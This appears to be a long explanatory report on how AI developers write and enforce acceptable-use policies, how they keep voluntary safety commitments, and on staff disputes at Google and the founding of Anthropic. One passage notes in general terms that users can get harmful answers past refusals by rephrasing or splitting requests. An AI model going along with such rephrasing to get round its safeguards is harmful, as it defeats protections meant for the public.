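# How AI companies enforce their acceptable-use policies and keep their promises on outside advice and harm research

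## Three kinds of promise that AI companies make

AI companies make three kinds of public promise about the harm their products could do. They publish rules on what customers may use the products for, called an acceptable-use policy or usage policy. They also promise to do research on preventing harm and to take advice from outside experts. The rules for customers form part of a contract. The promises of research and advice mostly appear in pledges to governments, safety frameworks and company web pages, and a company that breaks them usually faces no penalty.

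### How people reach a model

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains models and sets the terms on which others use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred independent experts, defines the word more broadly in its glossary as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, which would include a small firm that adjusts somebody else's model.

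Many people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, and the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A tutoring company can connect its website to a developer's model this way, and its pupils may never learn whose model answers them. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models that other firms have trained.

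The remaining route is to download the model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without asking permission. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models. People often call them "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software by definition carries no restrictions on use, but a developer can release an open-weight model under a licence that prohibits many uses.

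Several other companies may thus stand between the company that trained the model and the person who uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer, through one or more deployers who adapt the model to a particular job, to the user. Users know best what they intend to do with the system and what would happen if it failed, but they may not know about weaknesses that the developer or a deployer has already found.

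Developers also have more control over models they host themselves. They can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut a customer off or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. Websites that host downloads can remove a model, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

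### Why a general-purpose model needs rules on use

A program that only reads chest X-rays can go wrong in a limited number of ways. It can miss a tumour or report one that is not there, and the firm that built it and the hospital that bought it can both foresee these errors. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues more generally that when a system has one purpose, its developer and deployer know its possible harms or can at least foresee them. But developers build general-purpose models for others to customise and reuse, so they cannot list the uses and therefore cannot list the harms. They also cannot easily remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones, because a model that writes good software can help to write malicious software, and one that summarises scientific papers might help somebody plan an attack.

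Developers respond partly by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, calls the standards behind this work a model behaviour policy and distinguishes it from an acceptable-use policy, which governs what people do. The two overlap because developers often train their models to refuse requests that their acceptable-use policies forbid. But many developers also train their models to be polite without forbidding customers to generate rude text.

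Refusals alone would miss a lot of misuse, because users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Some harms also depend on facts that the model can't learn from the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids people to look for security holes in a computer system without the owner's authorisation but allows the same work with it. Authorised and unauthorised users may send identical requests. A rule that applies to the user can distinguish these cases even when the model cannot, and it gives the company grounds to act against someone who lied about having permission.

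### Rules, research and advice

An acceptable-use policy is the part of a company's contract or licence that sets out what its models may not be used for. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to use its services for fraud, scams or spam. The developer gives the policy legal force by including it in the terms of service that a customer accepts or, for an open-weight model, in the copyright licence that accompanies the download. A model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but a user who ignores that list does not normally break a contract.

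A developer that publishes rules for its customers is also promising everyone else that it will act on violations. OpenAI states outright that it monitors and enforces its policies. The contractual wording is more guarded. Anthropic writes that it "may" warn, limit or suspend a user it suspects of a violation, which allows the company to act but does not require it to. It is firmer on a few matters, and writes that it "will" report to the authorities the child sexual abuse material it detects.

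A promise to research the harms of AI is a typical voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law required the company to make. In July 2023, for example, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would prioritise research on AI's risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Outside advice ranges from a single consultation to a standing advisory council, whose appointed experts advise the company but cannot make decisions for it. In its own account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) promises to use feedback from outside specialists when it identifies the risks of its models. A company can keep a promise like that, listen to the specialists, and still do what it had already planned.

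### Who enforces what

Enforcement covers everything anyone does to make a rule or promise hold: screening customers, detecting violations, imposing penalties, hearing appeals and letting outsiders check compliance. Under an acceptable-use policy, customers must follow the rules and the company does nearly all of the enforcement.

Much daily enforcement relies on classifiers, automated programs that label a request, an answer or an account as likely to break a rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model that run alongside a conversation. If a classifier flags what looks like an attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer toward something harmless or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. The company also investigates patterns of violations and may then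 warn the user or close the account. The same company therefore writes the rules, watches for violations, decides whether a user has broken the rules and chooses the penalty. Klyman observes that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their decisions.

Promises about outside advice and harm research bind the company itself, and often nobody enforces them the way the company enforces its policies on customers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that voluntary measures have no penalties and frequently no monitoring. A company may decline to take part, or it may sign and then do nothing, do half of what it promised, or do all of it in a way that nobody can verify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher about the leading laboratories, arguing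 that they define safety, assess themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, with no external verification.

Anthropic lists testing of its models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by METR, an independent evaluator, and it submits its periodic risk reports to outside review. But the company wrote that list itself and chose what to include.

One argument for leaving such promises voluntary, Wang and colleagues note, is that companies can try different ways of meeting them and follow one approach across countries with different laws. The line between voluntary promises and legal requirements is also moving. Anthropic now keeps two documents on severe risks, a voluntary policy and a framework for complying with SB 53, a California statute, and with other regulation. But legislators have not necessarily required companies to police their customers.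 When Klyman surveyed the field in 2024, the European Union's AI Act required developers to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to firms building on their models, but not to enforce them. China did require providers to act against illegal use, through measures such as warnings and suspensions.

People disagree about whether customers should bear so much of the responsibility. Klyman sees acceptable-use policies as a way to shift responsibility and legal liability from the company to the user. Corporate customers will probably comply because they fear lawsuits, but the average individual is unlikely to change much. Some users clearly should not be held responsible, such as a person in crisis who asks a model about self-harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that risk management suffers when the party responsible for a risk lacks practical control over it. Its example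 is a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model's developer can fix more reliably than several downstream firms each applying their own patch.

The best argument for placing rules on users is that they know what they intend and developers mostly do not. This is persuasive for fraud, where the wrong lies in the user's purpose, but hardly at all for leaked training data, where an honest user can cause the leak.

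When a company releases an open-weight model, its power over its customers is also weak. It cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines, and its licence may not hold up in court because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Klyman nonetheless expects most businesses to respect these licences, if only to avoid the legal risk.

### Five questions to put to a promise

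Rules for customers and promises by companies are written so differently that it helps to ask the same questions about each: whom it binds, what triggers action, who checks, what the penalty is, and who can see the result. The table applies these questions to Anthropic's rule against creating malware and to the 2023 promise to the White House on research.

| Question | Anthropic's rule against malware | The promise to prioritise research on societal risks |
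|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including through another firm's product | The companies that signed |
| What triggers action? | Anthropic's suspicion of a violation | The wording names no event, deadline or amount |
| Who checks? | Anthropic, with classifiers and human reviewers | The commitments give nobody this task |
| What is the penalty? | A warning, restricted access, suspension or loss of access | None |
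| Who can see the result? | The user who loses access, and the public so far as Anthropic publishes it | The public, so far as each company publishes it |

Anthropic can act against a customer on suspicion, which is a low bar, and does not promise to prove a violation first. It separates penalties from real-time safeguards, which block or limit an answer while the model is in use, so a user who runs into a block has not necessarily broken any rule. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake. There is no equivalent procedure for complaining that a company has done too little research under the White House promise.

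The research promise is hard to check. The companies committed themselves "generally" to advancing safety research, among other things, without specifying how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore had to make their own test, with four yes-or-no questions taken from the promise's text: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They looked for answers in documents that the companies had published. The method is consistent but, as they acknowledge, coarse. A company with one modest safety project could earn the same yes as one with a large department.

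Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company that has published nothing about its research has done any. The signatories promised the White House public reports on what their models can do and where they fall short, but not on their research. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also suggest a public report six months after signing, in which each company states what it did under each commitment and whether it would have done the same without signing.

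## The staff disputes that led to the promises

Several of the best-known promises followed disputes between AI companies and their employees. Google had one over a military contract in 2018 and another over a research paper in 2020, and a dispute at OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. Promises followed each dispute, but it is less clear how much the disputes caused them, or how long they last once the pressure ends.

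### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the deal as part of a push by Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. According to Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military*, internal emails obtained by the news site Gizmodo show that some Google officials expected Maven to lead to much more lucrative military work, including a cloud contract reputedly worth $10 billion.

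Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Project Maven in March 2018. Many employees objected that software for interpreting video could also help the military aim drone strikes. They wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel Maven and that it write, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

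The signatories made both moral and commercial arguments. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) reproduces their statement that Google could not outsource moral responsibility for its technology to third parties. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire. They did not accept the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, replying that Google's "direct reach into the lives of billions of users" set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). Outside academics, including Asaro, backed the staff and asked whether a company with users all over the world should help one country to dominate militarily.

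Greene at first defended the contract at a company-wide meeting. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed the letter, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June she told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The staff had asked for a cancellation, but Google went on serving the Pentagon until the contract ran out.

Six days later Google published *AI at Google: our principles*. It set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy, and then listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

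- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's promise was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the staff had asked for. Google ruled out weapons but said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It was unclear whether the new rule covered Maven, because it applied to technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Software that labels objects in drone video might be allowed because its main purpose is to interpret images, or forbidden because an officer uses the labels to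 pick a target. Google did not say which, and did not mention Maven in its announcement.

The ban on harmful technologies also had an exception for cases where Google believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) was a fair headline for a report on the pledge.

The staff had specifically asked for enforcement. Google described the principles as concrete standards that would govern its research, products and business decisions, but in the announcement it did not make anyone responsible for checking compliance or set a penalty for violations. It also declared "a willingness to adapt our approach" as it learned more. Google set up an outside advisory council in 2019 and dissolved it almost at once.

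### The end of the weapons pledge

Google kept the four exclusions for more than six years. An archived copy of its website still included them on 30 January 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). The company removed them on 4 February.

Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post published that day, gives the company's reasons. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could share. Google also saw a global competition for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win. It wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

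The first two reasons might justify rewriting an old document, but they don't explain why Google dropped a ban on weapons. A company can refuse to support some uses of a technology even if it is as common as the mobile phone. Only the argument about democracies is directly relevant to the change. It has some merit, because if one company refuses the work, another may take it. When Google gave up Maven, PBS News Hour noted that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were contenders for it again. But the staff had heard a version of this argument in 2018 and had rejected it.

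Parts of the old list survive in a weaker form, as considerations in a case-by-case judgement. Google still says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. Nothing specific replaced the exclusions for weapons and surveillance.

The post announced new principles without telling readers that the old list had been removed. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. A letter published by Senator Markey's office complained that the closest Google had come to acknowledging the change was a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly. The campaign group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), called the change a broken promise. Google had never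 said that the principles were permanent, but in 2018 it had called them "the right foundation" for the company and for the future development of AI, and few readers would have taken that to mean they were provisional.

Some employees were dismayed and joked about it on Google's internal message board, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Kastle FM. One joke showed Pichai searching for how to become a weapons contractor. This was a much weaker form of protest than a petition with thousands of names. Staff objected again in 2026 to a new Pentagon contract, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had less power than at the time of Maven. Google said in its 2026 report on responsible AI that the principles continue to guide its work, which now refers to the revised version.

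### The Ethical AI team and the review of research

In its 2018 principles, Google also committed itself to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration" in science. Two years later, Google researchers accused the company of suppressing a paper.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no errors on white men. In 2020 she and several co-authors, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind that now runs chatbots. According to AI News (2021), they asked whether such models can be too big and whether they increase prejudice and inequality. Google was using these models to improve its search engine, and its managers told Gebru to withdraw the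 paper.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She then heard nothing of substance for two months. In November, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper within about a week. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and was again told to retract the paper.

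Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the company required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. In his view, the paper ignored too much relevant research. It discussed the environmental cost of large models but left out later work on making them more efficient, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent ways to reduce it.

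These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gebru could have warned colleagues months ahead and still filed the paper late in the formal system. Missing references are also common in drafts, and authors can usually add them. The late filing does not explain why Google ordered a retraction instead of a revision, or why it kept the reviewers' names secret. Information Age quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, saying that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience may not have been typical, but if it was, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised one of its important technologies.

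The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. Dean said that Google accepted her resignation, while Gebru said that Google fired her. She had told Google that she would agree an end date and leave unless it met several conditions, including identifying everyone consulted about the paper. Google ended her employment immediately instead of agreeing a date with her. According to Gadgets 360, it gave as a reason an email she had sent to colleagues, which it described as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

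Her supporters published an open letter calling on Dean and the others involved to explain the process to the Ethical AI team and to the public, and demanding "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom" (Fortune, 2020). By early February 2021 other AI specialists had left the company.

Google fired Mitchell later that month. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Google's treatment of Gebru. Both accounts could be true, since an employee collecting evidence for a complaint may well break a rule on confidential data.

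Google also promised changes that February, when Dean told staff that it would streamline its process for publishing research and handle sensitive departures differently. Research managers said that they would introduce clearer review procedures by the middle of the year, including a questionnaire to help authors judge how risky a project was. This addressed Gebru's complaint about an opaque process, but managers could still stop a paper, so researchers did not get the academic freedom that the open letter had demanded. Outsiders have little chance of judging how well the procedures work because they rarely hear about papers that a company has blocked. They heard about this paper because its authors fought over it in public. It appeared at an academic conference in March 2021.

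### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of its early language models. He left at the end of 2020 and founded a competitor, Anthropic, with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. The staff at Google had tried to change their employer's behaviour, but Amodei's group gave up on changing OpenAI.

The first public account was friendly. OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". It quoted Amodei thanking Sam Altman, the chief executive, and saying that everyone shared the same goal. Departing executives and their employers often make such statements, so the announcement is weak evidence that they agreed.

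Amodei's own explanation has since become harsher. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and how to make safety more than something a company talks about because "it helps with recruiting". He denied the popular stories that his group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they disliked commercial products. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. The following year, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said his group had not felt OpenAI's leaders were "taking these things seriously". By June 2026 he was talking about dishonesty. He told Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he left because he could not trust OpenAI's leaders to mean what they said. A disagreement over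 safety was not enough to make someone leave, he said, and people at Anthropic disagreed with him too.

Amodei consistently says in these statements that the founders doubted OpenAI was sincere about safety. But all the statements come from him, and he made the public ones years later, as the head of a rival company. He avoids details and does not identify any OpenAI decision that he opposed. It is safer to describe the dispute that led to Anthropic's founding as one over trust, mainly about safety, than as one over any particular safety measure.

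In its announcement at the time, OpenAI called making AI safer "a company-wide priority" and promised to keep publishing research on the impact of AI, independently of its immediate product goals. It later set up a safety research group, the Superalignment team, and then disbanded it. Anthropic made its promise through its legal form, as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Willison (2026) quotes the purpose in the 2021 incorporation papers, which was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity.

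It is hard to imagine what would clearly break such a promise, so Anthropic's conduct is more informative. Amodei points out that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety. The delay probably cost it a good deal of money. Anthropic also paid for years of research into the inner workings of models that had no commercial value at the time. In 2023 it published a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter security and safeguards as its models become more dangerous. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admits the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. He has also said that AI companies, left to themselves, cannot be trusted to keep to voluntary plans, though he hopes Anthropic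 will.

### Did the disputes cause the promises?

A promise that follows a staff dispute may have another cause. Companies also make promises to calm a press scandal, reduce legal risk, satisfy customers or preempt regulation.

Staff pressure explains the Maven case well. Google's management wanted the contract and hoped for bigger ones, but within about two months of the staff letter it had decided not to seek renewal and had published a policy on military uses. A published policy was one of the letter's two demands. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report in which three people at the meeting said Greene told them Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Wakabayashi and Shane wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*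 (2018) that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

"Backlash" could include bad publicity. The roles of the press and the staff are hard to separate, because Gizmodo broke the story and its later reports relied on leaks from employees. The signatories also cited the threat to Google's reputation in their argument. But much of the newspaper coverage was about the petition and the resignations, so the scandal would have been far smaller without the staff. The customer was the Pentagon, which had no reason to want the pledge, and the coverage mentions no lawsuit or upcoming law that would explain it. The dispute explains Google's seven objectives less well, because the staff had not demanded rules on privacy or scientific standards, and Google might have published something similar anyway.

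Customers and competition explain the 2025 reversal better. Google cited national security and the global race in AI. AFP noted that the change came just weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Google was trying to please the new administration. Many Google employees presumably still disliked military work. They had won in 2018, when losing an engineer was expensive and the military business was small, but they could not protect that win once the business became more attractive. Microsoft's staff protested its Israeli contracts during the same later period.

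Google's promises about research review have more than one plausible cause. They directly addressed the staff's complaint, and Google made them while its researchers were leaving. But Google also faced a press scandal and had legal worries about its treatment of employees. The week Gebru left, Fortune (2020) reported that the US labour board had accused Google, in a separate case, of using dismissals and intimidation to suppress workplace activism. Gebru herself did not think internal argument achieved much. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents and seek outside pressure, citing the Congressional Black Caucus, which she credited with forcing technology companies to report their diversity figures. She also recalled that Google had backed off in an earlier conflict when her lawyers threatened to sue.

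In Anthropic's case, the dispute clearly led to the company's founding, and the company then made the promises. Its customers are part of the reason it has kept making them. Amodei told Bloomberg that businesses care a lot about trust and long-term relationships, and that Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses partly because this fitted its values. If businesses do care about trust, a reputation for safety also helps Anthropic sell to them. Nobody can therefore infer the founders' motives from the promises alone, although the commercial benefit doesn't make the promises insincere.

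Amodei also claims that Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt scaling policies within a few months. Google did introduce its version after Anthropic's, but in 2024, the following year, so "a few months" slightly understates the gap. Governments were also pressing companies for safety commitments in this period, and that pressure could have produced much of the same result. It certainly explains the White House promises of July 2023 better than any staff dispute does, because an argument inside Google or OpenAI cannot account for seven companies accepting the same text on the same day.

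These disputes also explain little about the rules for customers. The Maven protesters wanted to limit what Google itself would build and sell, and Gebru wanted to publish her research. When Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, it noted that its product policies and terms of use, which contain their own prohibitions, remained in force.

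## What acceptable-use policies forbid

People accept Anthropic's acceptable-use policy by using the Claude app, because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include it. Business customers accept separate terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate its usage policies and any other guidelines it provides in writing, so OpenAI can add rules without negotiating a new contract with each customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products, and these rules prevail if they conflict with the main agreement. An OpenAI business customer who wants to know the rules therefore has to read at least the *Business Terms*, the usage policies and the *Service terms*.

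A licence written for one open-weight model can come to cover many others. Klyman reported in 2024 that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence. A developer may also restrict the use of its hosted service but not of the weights it releases. Mistral, a French company, prohibited 38 uses in the terms for its hosted service at that time, but it released the weights of Mixtral-8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no restrictions on use.

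Anthropic's policy also covers pupils who use Claude through a tutoring website, although they have probably never seen the policy. The tutoring company accepted the contract and could lose its access to Claude if its pupils break the rules.

### Bans, conditions and rules for particular products

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, has three layers. The first prohibits certain uses for everybody, in 15 sections on matters such as weapons, fraud and children's safety. The second allows certain risky uses on conditions. For instance, a clinic may use Claude to help diagnose a patient if a qualified person reviews the diagnosis and the clinic tells the patient that it used AI.

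The third layer adds rules for certain kinds of products. A company that runs a public chatbot has to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, is responsible for what the agent does. Cornelißen warns product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) that they can't excuse a violation by saying the agent acted on its own.

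Even the universal bans have exceptions. Anthropic forbids impersonation but permits clearly labelled parody. It forbids tracking people without their consent, but a bank may screen an account for fraud if the customer has agreed.

In its policy of 20 November 2026, OpenAI writes conditions into its bans instead of listing conditional uses separately. It prohibits real-money gambling outright, but it prohibits automating high-stakes actions only when done "without human review" and police work only when done "without our review and approval". A customer can meet the first condition by assigning an employee to review the actions, but only OpenAI can approve police work.

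Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) starts by prohibiting dangerous and illegal activities, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism. According to Search Engine Journal, Google may allow some otherwise prohibited uses in education, journalism, science or art, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. Google decides when this broad exception applies. The Journal described the exception as new language, while Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented the same revision as a simplification that added no new policies.

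### What thirty policies contained in 2024

Klyman's study is the widest comparison of acceptable-use policies and covers them as they stood in April 2024. Klyman started from an existing list of developers and looked for binding restrictions in each company's terms of service. If there were none, he checked the licence of the company's best-known model, and then any separate document that the terms or licence referred to. He found policies from 30 developers, of which 19 were American and 12 published the weights of their main models.

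Klyman then read the 30 policies line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited, and reread them all to mark which uses each policy named. Anthropic named 69, more than any other developer. OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six.

Misinformation and harassment were the most common bans, each appearing in 26 policies. Twenty-one policies named child sexual abuse or other harm to children. Only nine named political uses such as campaigning, and only seven named weapons.

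Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability, since more of them explicitly banned misinformation than child abuse material. This inference is weak because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general, and child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so companies had little need to name it. Much misinformation is legal, so banning it requires a specific rule. Klyman's count is therefore a better measure of how detailed a policy is than of how much it forbids.

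Developers of open-weight models named 24.5 prohibited uses on average, compared with 20 for other developers, although they have far less power to enforce their rules. Klyman thinks this may partly explain their longer lists, because a ban that a company cannot enforce places little burden on it. Many of these developers also reuse standard licences that come with a long list of restrictions.

Klyman measured agreement between two developers as the share of the 127 uses on which their policies matched, counting a use that neither mentioned as a match. This makes short policies look alike. Two policies that each named six uses, with none in common, would still match on 115 of the 127, or 91%. The low scores of the longer policies are more informative. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six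 developers' policies on less than 60% of the uses. To enforce every developer's rules, Amazon would have to run several quite different systems.

Dozens of other developers had no acceptable-use policy for their models. xAI, for example, released the weights of Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Some developers go without a policy to encourage research, and others do so to attract corporate customers whose lawyers might prefer a model without restrictions.

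The study found much less about enforcement. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten of them disclosed some general information about how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman points out that a company that publishes a policy gets good publicity even if it spends nothing on enforcing it.

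### Where the companies differ

The table compares the current rules of Anthropic and OpenAI with the rules Klyman found at four other developers in April 2024. Some of those four have since revised their policies.

| Subject | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Other developers, April 2024 (Klyman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, testing or operating weapons, including targeting software and armed drones | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons | Meta and Mistral named weapons; Google and DeepSeek did not |
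| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition | Bans live biometric identification in public and facial recognition databases without consent | Google banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
| Elections | Bans deceiving voters, suppressing turnout and disrupting elections, but not campaigning as such | Bans political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek had no explicit ban on campaigning |
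| Sexual content | Bans all sexually explicit content, including erotic chats | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual content involving minors, but not adult content in general | Meta and Mistral banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence; DeepSeek's ban was broader |
| High-stakes decisions | Requires a qualified human reviewer and disclosure to the person affected; bans use for criminal justice decisions | Bans automation without human review | Google and Meta restricted legal and financial advice |
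| Training rival models | Bans training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission | Bans using its models or outputs to help train a substitute for them | Google and DeepSeek banned building a competing service; Meta banned training other models on outputs; Mistral had no explicit ban |

The companies largely agree on crimes such as fraud and child abuse, so the table focuses on uses that the law often leaves them free to allow or ban. For example, Anthropic bans erotic fiction, which adults may legally read in most countries, while OpenAI's policy has no general rule against it. OpenAI does ban political campaigning, which Anthropic's policy does not generally forbid.

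The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited content that endangers national security, subverts state power, undermines national unity or damages "the honor and interests of the state". Klyman traces this wording to official Chinese guidance, which lists 31 risks that developers must guard against.

### What changed in the latest revisions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) is the earliest text in the company's version history, and the current version is the fifth. OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, a rule its current policy does not include. OpenAI has also dropped more important restrictions, including one on "military and warfare" in January 2024.

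Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. Anthropic made some of them because it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. It already prohibited this, but the relevant rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

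Anthropic has now gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section, which covers commercial as well as political deception. The section forbids fake reviews, hidden sponsorship, networks of websites that pretend to be independent, and planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. For example, a supplement maker could not use Claude to fill twenty supposedly independent health sites with the same claim in the hope that chatbots would repeat it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this rule, because Claude's answers get worse if the web fills up with such sites.

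Anthropic has also loosened its rules on politics twice. It used to prohibit lobbying and campaign content in general. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company thought this ban appropriate when the effect of AI-generated content on democracy was unknown, but that users found it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced it with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters using personal data. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the 2026 version of the policy no longer bans this targeting.

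Anthropic now apparently allows a campaign to give Claude a list of voters and ask for a different letter to each, such as one about pensions and another about school places. The campaign still may not lie in the letters, conceal who sent them, or use private information without permission. Anthropic calls this refocusing its elections section, but it is a substantive change in what the company permits. In 2025 Anthropic said that it wanted to prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive", and a letter based on a voter's personal profile can be invasive even if every word is true.

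Anthropic's rules on high-risk advice have become more exact. *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced them in 2024 for uses such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In 2025 the company limited them to outputs that reach consumers, so it was unclear whether they applied to a bank that used Claude internally to rank loan applicants. The 2026 version clearly covers the bank. It lists 11 areas, including credit, housing, employment and insurance, and describes the decisions that count in each.

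In these areas, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before anyone relies on it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI, though it does not have to name Claude.

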